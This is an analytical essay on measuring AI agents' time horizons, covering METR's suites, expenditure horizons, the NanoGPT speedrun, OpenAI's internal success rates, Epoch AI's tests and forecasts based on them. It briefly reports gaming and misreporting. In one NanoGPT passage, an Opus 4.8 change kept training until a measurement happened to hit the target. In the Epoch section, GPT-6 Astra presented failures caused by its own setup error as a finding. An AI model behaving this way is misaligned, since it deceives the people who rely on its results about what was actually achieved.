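The reanalysis also shows that a model's repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs of one task therefore give much less information than single runs of six different tasks, so METR can't make up for the shortage of long tasks by running the existing ones more often.

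METR's chart seems to track ability closely even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities directly and rescaled them, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their own recalculated horizons matched less well.

The conversion from ability to time horizon could be inaccurate again above 30 hours, where there are no data. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, one week and one month of human work, a small gain in ability would make the horizon jump from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply in that range, horizons could stall even while models kept improving at the same rate.

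### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

After the correction, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon on the original suite was 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 seems to have been able to attempt far bigger jobs than GPT-5, but to have gained much less in reliability.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably widened mostly because of how the curves were fitted. After METR's rough correction for errors in the human times, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only six times its 80% horizon. The ratio is about five if all models share a common slope. A common slope makes the ratio the same for every model, so it can't show whether the gap has changed. But it predicts better than separate slopes do, which suggests that the differences between those slopes are largely noise.

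The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement either, because METR reads it off the same curve as the 50% horizon. Kwa points out that if a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has improved.

METR's alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, so a reasonable range for Opus 4.6 is one to a little over two hours. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) goes much further, claiming that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. This disagreement is a good reason not to plan around a precise figure. Still, on all of METR's own fits, an agent with a "12-hour horizon" fails at least one in five tasks that take a person half a working day.

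The curve becomes useless at 99%. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute for GPT-5 but only 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 is clearly the better model. This happens because Opus 4.6's curve is flatter.

According to Kwa, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each approximate length to measure the 99% horizon properly. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score on that many tasks barely supports a claim of 99% reliability. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

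If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Companies that want to leave agents unsupervised on work where errors have serious consequences need to measure reliability at this level, and they can't do that with time horizons.

### Why the trend holds up better

ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including those that altered the horizons most. If the doubling time is 131 days and every model's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date at which models reach a given horizon shifts by only about five months.

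Errors that grow with task length are more serious. One such error would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their fast times would make long tasks look too short, so the newest models would have longer horizons than METR calculated, and growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this error and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

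This kind of error has little effect on the long-run trend because the trend covers such a wide range of task lengths. Kwa notes that the suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the labels are right for the shortest tasks but twice too long for the longest, correcting them would remove about one of those 13 doublings. But growth during 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, was only about 2.4 doublings on the original suite, so correcting an error of the same size would remove over two fifths of it.

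The evidence for exponential growth since 2019 is much stronger than the evidence for a particular growth rate since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR's fits don't use the models' release dates, so the method can't have produced the trend. Kwa also stands by the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, but says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

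Other benchmarks support METR's trend, but less strongly than one would expect from how many there are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that a single curve fitted progress on the WeirdML coding tasks well from June 2023 to February 2026, but it used language models to estimate how long the tasks take humans, because measured times weren't available. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR Graph*, published in Transformer, that many of the benchmarks in METR's comparison across domains use guessed times and unrealistic tasks, as METR's own suite does, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. He is right that such benchmarks can't count as independent confirmations, but they still make it less likely that the trend is just a quirk of METR's own tasks.

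The definition of the horizon can change the growth rate far more than any of these errors. The forum essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so it defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

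Comparing agents with people is fairer than requiring a fixed success rate, but the resulting 1.9-month figure is much weaker evidence than the trend it challenges. If the agent and human success curves fall at similar rates, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the exact slopes. It also depends on human failures that METR considers partly irrelevant.

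Future growth is uncertain even if the record of past growth is reliable. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the results from METR's revised suite. All four matched the data about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but their forecasts differed widely.

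## July to November 2026: measures for longer and less checkable work

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find the limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before had solved. METR was more critical of the model's work on a separate, open-ended research task, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

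METR therefore needed much longer tasks, and tasks that no test program can score. Its first new measure that summer covered only work with a clear numerical goal and replaced human hours with money, and it met neither need.

### An exchange rate between agents and people

A time horizon counts each run as a success or a failure, so an agent that almost matches an expert gets the same score as one that achieves nothing. It also doesn't specify how much the agent may spend. The budget hardly mattered when agents stalled long before they had cost as much as a person, but it becomes important if an agent is still making progress after spending thousands of dollars.

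In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure for optimisation problems, where the goal is to improve a number such as a program's running time. It is the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The budget can include wages, tokens and the computers needed for experiments. The agent would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

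Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $1,000 of their time. An agent finds easy improvements quickly and then slows down, so after x dollars it has sped the program up by 2√(x/1000) percent.

| Money spent | Gain by people | Gain by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.25% | 1% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 4% | 4% |
| $9,000 | 9% | 6% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $4,000, but a sensible buyer would stop using it after the first $1,000, because beyond that each dollar buys more when spent on people. At that point the agent has delivered 2%, for which people would have charged $2,000, so the buyer has saved $1,000, only a quarter of the horizon.

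METR uses a model of apple-picking to explain why a buyer would not do better by paying for the first $1,000 of agent work again and again. If agents can reach only the low apples, the first agent picks them and leaves none for the second. People can still reach the higher apples, so their returns fall more slowly. If agents' returns never fell below people's, the two curves would not cross and there would be no expenditure horizon.

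### Six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Many recent gains came in small steps, which suits the method because irregular breakthroughs would make the price of progress hard to estimate.

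To find that price, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates were too low where METR could compare them with the contributors' own. In one case, the contributor recalled 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the model's estimate, based on the small change that resulted, was about seven. After a correction, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

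METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to beat the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise and disappeared when METR reran the programs. The two strongest models made small but real gains of about 1.5% (a little over a second) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

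The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models at the low end. The improvement at the crossing point, which is the horizon divided by the price, varies less over part of this range. For Opus 4.8, it is 1.3% at $2,500 and 1.4% at $10,000. "About 1.5% faster" is therefore a more reliable summary of what the agent did than "$3,300".

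Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold used the processors inefficiently. But the agents had largely stopped improving, so a cheaper scaffold would probably not have helped them much.

The starting point was also hard to choose. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which people had found after that date. METR discarded those runs as evidence and started from a record recent enough that the models showed no knowledge of later ones. But AI had already contributed to the program by then, so some of the easier improvements may already have been made.

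The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas fit to merge. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the agent found by studying the timing of each step. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by combining a few settings in different ways. One rejected change from Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end until a measurement happened to reach the target.

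Human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but they more often came up with changes to the model's design that could help elsewhere. So the agents were worse than people at choosing what to try, even on a problem with an exact score.

Later models did better on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of the contest. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on this test and information from Anthropic. The test is narrow for such a broad conclusion. METR also doesn't know whether Anthropic or OpenAI trains models on NanoGPT, and such training would make an agent look better at general optimisation than it is. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

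### People and agents on the same problem

The expenditure horizon compares an agent alone with people alone, although most developers would use both. A person who chooses promising ideas and leaves the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this arrangement. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further.

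Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast by this measure. This is the speedup from using a newer model instead of an older one, because nobody in the comparison worked without AI. The measure also counts only active human time, so it excludes any time an agent works while its user is away.

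Setting the task in advance avoids the problem that undermined METR's second trial of open-source developers, who held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But it also meant that participants had no say in what to work on. If a better model mainly affects which projects people choose, for better or worse, this design can't measure that effect.

### A horizon of one working week

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported on METR's new task suite, TH2. It includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the longest task in the old suite, which took about 30 hours. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached horizons of about one working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and MIT Technology Review. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

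A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth a year. METR's January estimates of the doubling time for models released since 2024 were 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on the revised one. The new rate is consistent with the fast growth of recent years and does not suggest a further speed-up.

The length of the horizon is also about what earlier results suggested. Increasing from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 in February, and GPT-6 Astra led the Terminal-Bench leaderboard by September. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was closer to eight hours, as some of METR's alternative calculations suggest, the increase would take a little over eight months. This is a rough check, since the two horizons come from different suites.

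A model with a time horizon of a working week is still far from doing week-long work dependably. If that is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the model fails about half of the tasks that take a person a week. Its 80% horizon would be about eight hours with METR's usual slope of 0.6, and less than four hours with the flatter slope of Opus 4.6. With the same two slopes, it would succeed on 23 to 31% of tasks that take a person a month.

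METR estimated most of the human times in TH2, as it had for the longest tasks in the previous suite, instead of measuring them. The scale now depends much more on estimates, because they make up most of it.

Errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time as well as the horizons. If the labels were right at about five hours, Opus 4.5's horizon on the previous suite, but twice as long as they should be at 40 hours, the horizon would really have doubled 1.9 times between those two points instead of 2.9. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then become about 5.5 months.

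Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, the problem that Nguyen and Fithian found in the old suite would remain, because a task that takes a person a week is not necessarily much harder for an agent than one that takes a day. In October, shortly before METR's report, they recommended that anyone who extends a suite to longer tasks publish plots of difficulty against human time, and that readers use those plots when interpreting the horizons.

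*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes that forecasters stop relying on human time alone. It argues that they need task features that are measurable and interpretable, have a stable trend, and together explain why a task is hard. Human time alone probably doesn't explain this, and it is becoming harder to measure. The paper suggests adding the combined cost of the people and AI that complete the task. If a developer spends three hours at $150 an hour and the agents use $50 of tokens, the task costs $500.

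This is easier to observe than unaided human time, because developers who already work with agents produce such figures in their jobs. But the cost of a task falls whenever better or cheaper models come out. A forecaster would have to fix a date or a set of tools, because otherwise the same task would measure as smaller as agents improved.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's report also covers tasks that no program can score. These tasks are relevant to whether AI could take over AI research, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking before optimising an answer.

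In one task, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

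These two results can both be correct only if METR's passing bar is lower than the standard for a design its staff would use.

People also find it hard to design evaluations, because they have to choose an ability that matters, write instructions that allow every valid solution, and foresee how an agent might cheat. Terminal-Bench 2.0's developers had to repair nearly a third of its tasks. It would help to know how many human-designed evaluations METR's staff would have accepted without knowing who wrote them. METR's study of software patches included such a comparison, which changed the interpretation of the AI results.

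A count of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a model produces a useful design one time in four, ten attempts will all fail about 6% of the time. The chance that 30 attempts all fail is about one in 5,600.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This November task is probably the same as, or similar to, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a set of conceptual arguments that come with ratings. METR had used LMCA in September to test two new models, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

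Ratings make it possible to score a model by how well it agrees with them, but they are less clear-cut than whether a program compiles, because thoughtful people can disagree about whether an argument is good. When raters disagree, no judge can match all of them, so a model's score means little without a human score for comparison.

Rating an argument a few paragraphs long also takes a person only minutes, yet models with time horizons of about a week on other work did it less well than people. This weakness can't come from errors piling up over a long task. A time horizon would miss it, because that measure counts any task that takes a person a few minutes as easy.

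In September, METR used a third kind of test, Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. This requires both stamina and judgement. An agent that measures the wrong thing can do every later step correctly and still produce a useless report. The criticism of Mythos 5 in June concerned the same sort of work.

### Whether judgement will catch up

These results could mean that horizons for judgement-heavy work will grow at the same rate as those for checkable work, with a fixed delay. Computer use is a precedent, since its horizons were far shorter than those for programming in 2025 but grew at a similar rate. If horizons for judgement-heavy work were always a tenth of those for checkable work, they would be 3.3 doublings behind, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling.

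On the other reading, training on checkable tasks does little for judgement, so the gap will widen. Reinforcement learning can use tests to grade thousands of programs quickly, but it may take months to find out whether a single choice of research direction was good. If judgement horizons doubled each year while horizons on checkable tasks grew tenfold, a tenfold gap would become fiftyfold after one year.

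The improvement in evaluation design is evidence against the extreme version of the second reading, in which nothing carries over, but it doesn't show how much did. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 on judgement more directly, for instance by having people or other models grade its answers. Better writing might also have helped the designs meet METR's standard without improving the underlying ideas.

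The NanoGPT runs offer some support for the second reading, since the agents had an exact score to pursue and still mostly tuned settings. So does Epoch AI's test of six models on its own work, because the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were among those Hong found inadequate. Both results show a gap at one moment, but not whether it is growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside AI companies to argue that it is.

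METR's judgement tasks can't show which reading is right. There are few of them, and the reported progress on evaluation design consists of two verbal grades a year apart, "clearly below" and "borderline above". Both readings predict that a newer model will do better than an older one. Telling them apart would require comparing the size of that improvement with a year's progress on code, and the verbal grades don't measure its size.

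An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress for a long time. Suppose a useful evaluation design requires five separate choices to be right. A model that gets each one right 60% of the time produces a useful design in about 8% of attempts, compared with about 33% at 80% per choice and 59% at 90%. METR's staff could go from rejecting nearly everything to accepting most of it while the model improved at a steady pace, but at the start that model would look the same as one that had stopped improving at 60%.

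Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He also thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Part of the difficulty is practical. METR's researchers have to read more designs for each new model, and they would have to judge them by the same standard they used the year before.

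## Autumn 2026: success rates on real work inside AI organisations

In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents many jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents finished 46% of them without human help. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best models had time horizons of about a working week on METR's new suite. The models belong to roughly the same generation, but METR chooses tasks it can describe fully and assess, while OpenAI's researchers handed over whatever they needed done.

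The complaint that benchmarks are too tidy doesn't apply to records of real work, but nobody sets the tasks, the human completion times or the standard of success in advance.

### Twenty-five agent hours per working day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent run time, including time run by subagents, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 agent hours per eight-hour human day. Three agents running for eight hours each count as three agent-workdays, as does one agent running for 24 hours.

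In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures only run time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full workday to it.

Run time had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Use varied widely among researchers. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

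### How OpenAI counted a success

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether other agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours.

Four to eight hours is the estimated time a human would need for these tasks, but Kahn took it to be the time the agents had worked. The agent may have needed only 20 minutes.

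OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A researcher who asks an agent to repair a crashed training script can see whether the script now runs, but one who asks why a model got worse at arithmetic may never find out whether the agent's explanation was right. If uncertain tasks are mostly of the second kind, and agents are worse at them, the published success rates are too high. The effect could be large. With 46 successes, 54 failures and 50 uncertain outcomes, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

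The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
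| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a strict standard. If more than half of the successes in the longer band still involved an intervention in October, the success rate with help would be over 70%. Some interventions were probably unnecessary, because researchers also step in when they change their minds or get impatient. In METR's tests nobody can step in, so an agent that goes slightly wrong has a chance to recover by itself.

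In the September report, OpenAI also made the bolder claim that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, so the claim is about aided work, not unaided work.

Success also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The gap may exist because monitoring tasks are smaller. Even so, the overall rate must depend heavily on what researchers choose to delegate. If they delegated only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 39% would lift overall success from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

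OpenAI cautioned that such changes could account for part of the increase since March. The changes could also have hidden some progress, because people give agents harder work as they come to trust them. In its September report, OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and it saw a similar shift among individual Codex users outside the company. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

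Agents can be very valuable to researchers even if they fail most four-hour tasks. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

### Epoch AI grades models as employees

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on real work, but it chose the 11 tasks in advance and graded each result against a rubric, a checklist of what an employee's work would have to achieve. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

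In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They still consider this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The items the models met may also have been mostly the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

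In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An employee who made the same mistake might have noticed that so many missing answers pointed to a problem with the setup.

Fable 5.1 had trouble learning from examples. It received many samples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch AI designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

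In November, Hong tested six models that included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee.

That verdict partly reflects how Epoch AI maintains its tasks. Hong and her colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models may never pass the test, however much work it hands over to them. The test also doesn't produce a time horizon, so it can't show whether models failed because the tasks were long or because they required judgement.

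### From an ECI score to a time horizon

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's own data to challenge forecasts based on METR's trend. He argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work because they favour tasks clear-cut enough for a machine to judge success. His evidence is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside the two companies. The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

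For comparison, Naam needed the horizon that METR's trend would predict for each company's model. METR's older suite could no longer measure the best models precisely, so he used projections based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(a · (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. Epoch AI estimates all these values together. Models don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough of them overlap. If GPT-5 has scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores help to link models that took only one of the two.

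The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Gemini 4 Argon also scored 166.

An ECI score says nothing about hours until someone compares it with METR's measurements. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while METR's horizons have grown exponentially. A forecaster can therefore work out how many ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Call this number k. A model with score E then has a projected horizon of

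h = h₀ · 2^((E − E₀) / k)

where E₀ and h₀ are the score and horizon of a model that METR has measured.

With METR's 131-day doubling time, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so k is about 5 points per doubling. GPT-5 scored 150 and had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original suite. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher, or 3.2 doublings, so its projected 80% horizon is about 3.8 hours. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, k falls to 4.2 and the projection rises to nearly six hours.

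### Twelve minutes instead of six hours

Naam's projection for OpenAI's models is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, and his projection for Google's models is 41 times as long as Google's. His projection for the best AI systems as of 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's.

These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the projections for the companies' own models were between six and seven hours, about a quarter of the 26.7-hour figure. The smaller ratios are more informative because they compare agents at work with a projection for the same model.

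Naam's 12-minute horizon is consistent with agents finishing 46% of tasks worth two to four hours. If the tasks in OpenAI's two bands took 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), a METR-type curve through their success rates of 46% and 35% has a slope of 0.46. That curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12.

The slope is shallow, so a small change in the required reliability greatly changes the horizon. The 80% horizon is also less certain than the 50% horizon because it lies well below the two bands used here. The gap is still large at 50%, since a 40-hour working week is 18 times as long as 2.2 hours.

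### What the objections could explain

Naam has responded to critics who argued that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks were impossible. It is also unclear whose working hours each organisation counts.

The objection to the ECI has some basis. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. With k at 5, the mathematics score would give an 80% horizon of 6.7 hours and the software score only 2.9 hours. Since the internal tasks are mostly software and research work, using the overall score probably makes the projected horizon somewhat too long. Using the software score instead would shorten it by about a quarter.

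But the conversion can't account for most of the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, so the index would have to overrate GPT-6 Astra by more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's newer measurements also make an error that large unlikely, since they imply an 80% horizon of roughly four to eight hours for the best models. Naam's six to seven hours falls within that range, but his 26.7-hour projection is far above it.

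Naam also compares the internal figures with *AI 2027*, a scenario that doesn't use the ECI, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. These ratios show that the scenario was too optimistic about real work, but they don't help explain the difference between benchmarks and the workplace, because a forecast can miss for many reasons.

Anthropic's lead explains even less of the shortfall. On software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to a horizon about 1.5 times as long. Even if Anthropic's agents had a much larger lead at work, OpenAI's agents would still fall short of the projection for OpenAI's own model. Anthropic's lead is a stronger objection to the claim that agents everywhere have such short horizons.

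Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. It estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The figure therefore isn't a success rate. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less than OpenAI and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of Anthropic's progress.

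Impossible requests could explain a larger part of the gap. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a program without saying what it should do. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but they remain in a company's records. They especially affect the 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent has no such horizon if more than a fifth of requests are impossible.

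If agents could never have completed 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two bands, their success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon from the curve above would rise from 16 minutes to about 34. If 25% were impossible, the horizon would be 58 minutes. It would reach six hours only if about half of all requests were impossible, and experienced researchers who work with agents every day are unlikely to make that many impossible requests.

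Whose working time the hours represent could matter most. METR's hours are for skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI's September report says only that its hours are the estimated time "a human" would take, and a classifier that reads a researcher's conversation may well be estimating that researcher's time. In METR's small study of its own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes 12 minutes for someone who knows the code would take a newcomer between one hour and 3.6 hours.

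This would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. The ratios come from only a few issues, but high ratios make sense for short tasks, because a newcomer may need an hour to find the right file whether the repair takes five minutes or fifty. Someone who works on a project for a month learns the code along the way, so familiarity should explain more of the gap at 80%, where the tasks are short, than at 50%.

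The last two explanations together could account for the whole gap. If newcomers need five times as long and 15% of requests are impossible, the combined factor is about ten, which leaves a roughly threefold gap for messier work and unnecessary interventions to explain. If newcomers instead need 18 times as long, no gap remains. Neither number is known for OpenAI's tasks, so the 33-fold difference in hours is weak evidence of an equally large difference in ability, though Naam may still be right that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

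### Whether the gap is widening

Naam also argues that the internal 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolation or *AI 2027* predicted. This claim matters more for forecasts, because a fixed gap would only push the forecast dates back.

OpenAI's published rates give a mixed picture. Fitting the same kind of curve to the March figures gives these horizons:

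| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

At a 50% success rate, time horizons on real research tasks grew faster than METR's long-run trend but more slowly than on METR's new suite, where they doubled every 3.6 months. Over the seven months, the gap between the internal horizon and one that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown by about half at 50% success and tripled at 80%. Most of the widening therefore appears at 80%, where the estimate is weakest.

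Impossible requests could account for part of the gap. If they made up 15% of tasks in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks rose from 17 minutes to 34, doubling in a little over seven months. Familiarity with the code can't explain a widening gap unless the human standard also changed, because multiplying the horizons by a constant factor doesn't change their growth rate.

Changes in the tasks researchers delegate could have pushed the success rate up or down. Researchers may learn what agents are good at and give them more suitable tasks, which would raise the rate, or trust them more and give them vaguer, harder tasks, which would lower it. To separate the effect of delegation from changes in the models, OpenAI would have to give its March and October models the same sample of past requests.

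## From 2025 to 2026: forecasts built on the trend

If the best time horizon is h₀ and it doubles every D months, the number of months until it reaches a length H is

t = D · log₂(H / h₀)

METR's November results put h₀ at about 40 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.1 doublings from h₀, and a year is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings. The table counts from late November 2026 and compares METR's latest doubling time with the long-run one.

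| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 7 months (summer 2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| One work-year | 20 months (summer 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

At these dates, agents would still fail half the tasks. With METR's usual slope, reaching an 80% success rate would take another 2.3 doublings, which adds eight months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

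The forecast dates are also for benchmark tasks rather than real work. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records gave a 33-fold gap between the two. If that gap persists, real work lags benchmarks by five doublings, or about 18 months at the faster rate.

A widening gap affects the forecast more, because it changes the doubling time, D, as well as the starting point. OpenAI's published success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on its researchers' tasks in October, doubling every five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a work-month in 31 months and a work-year in 49. If it doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would take 22 and 35 months.

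### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been making these forecasts since March 2025, so there is already a record to check. Under the assumptions of METR's original study, a one-month horizon would arrive in autumn 2029, about 4.8 years after OpenAI's o1. At the current rate, it would arrive two years earlier.

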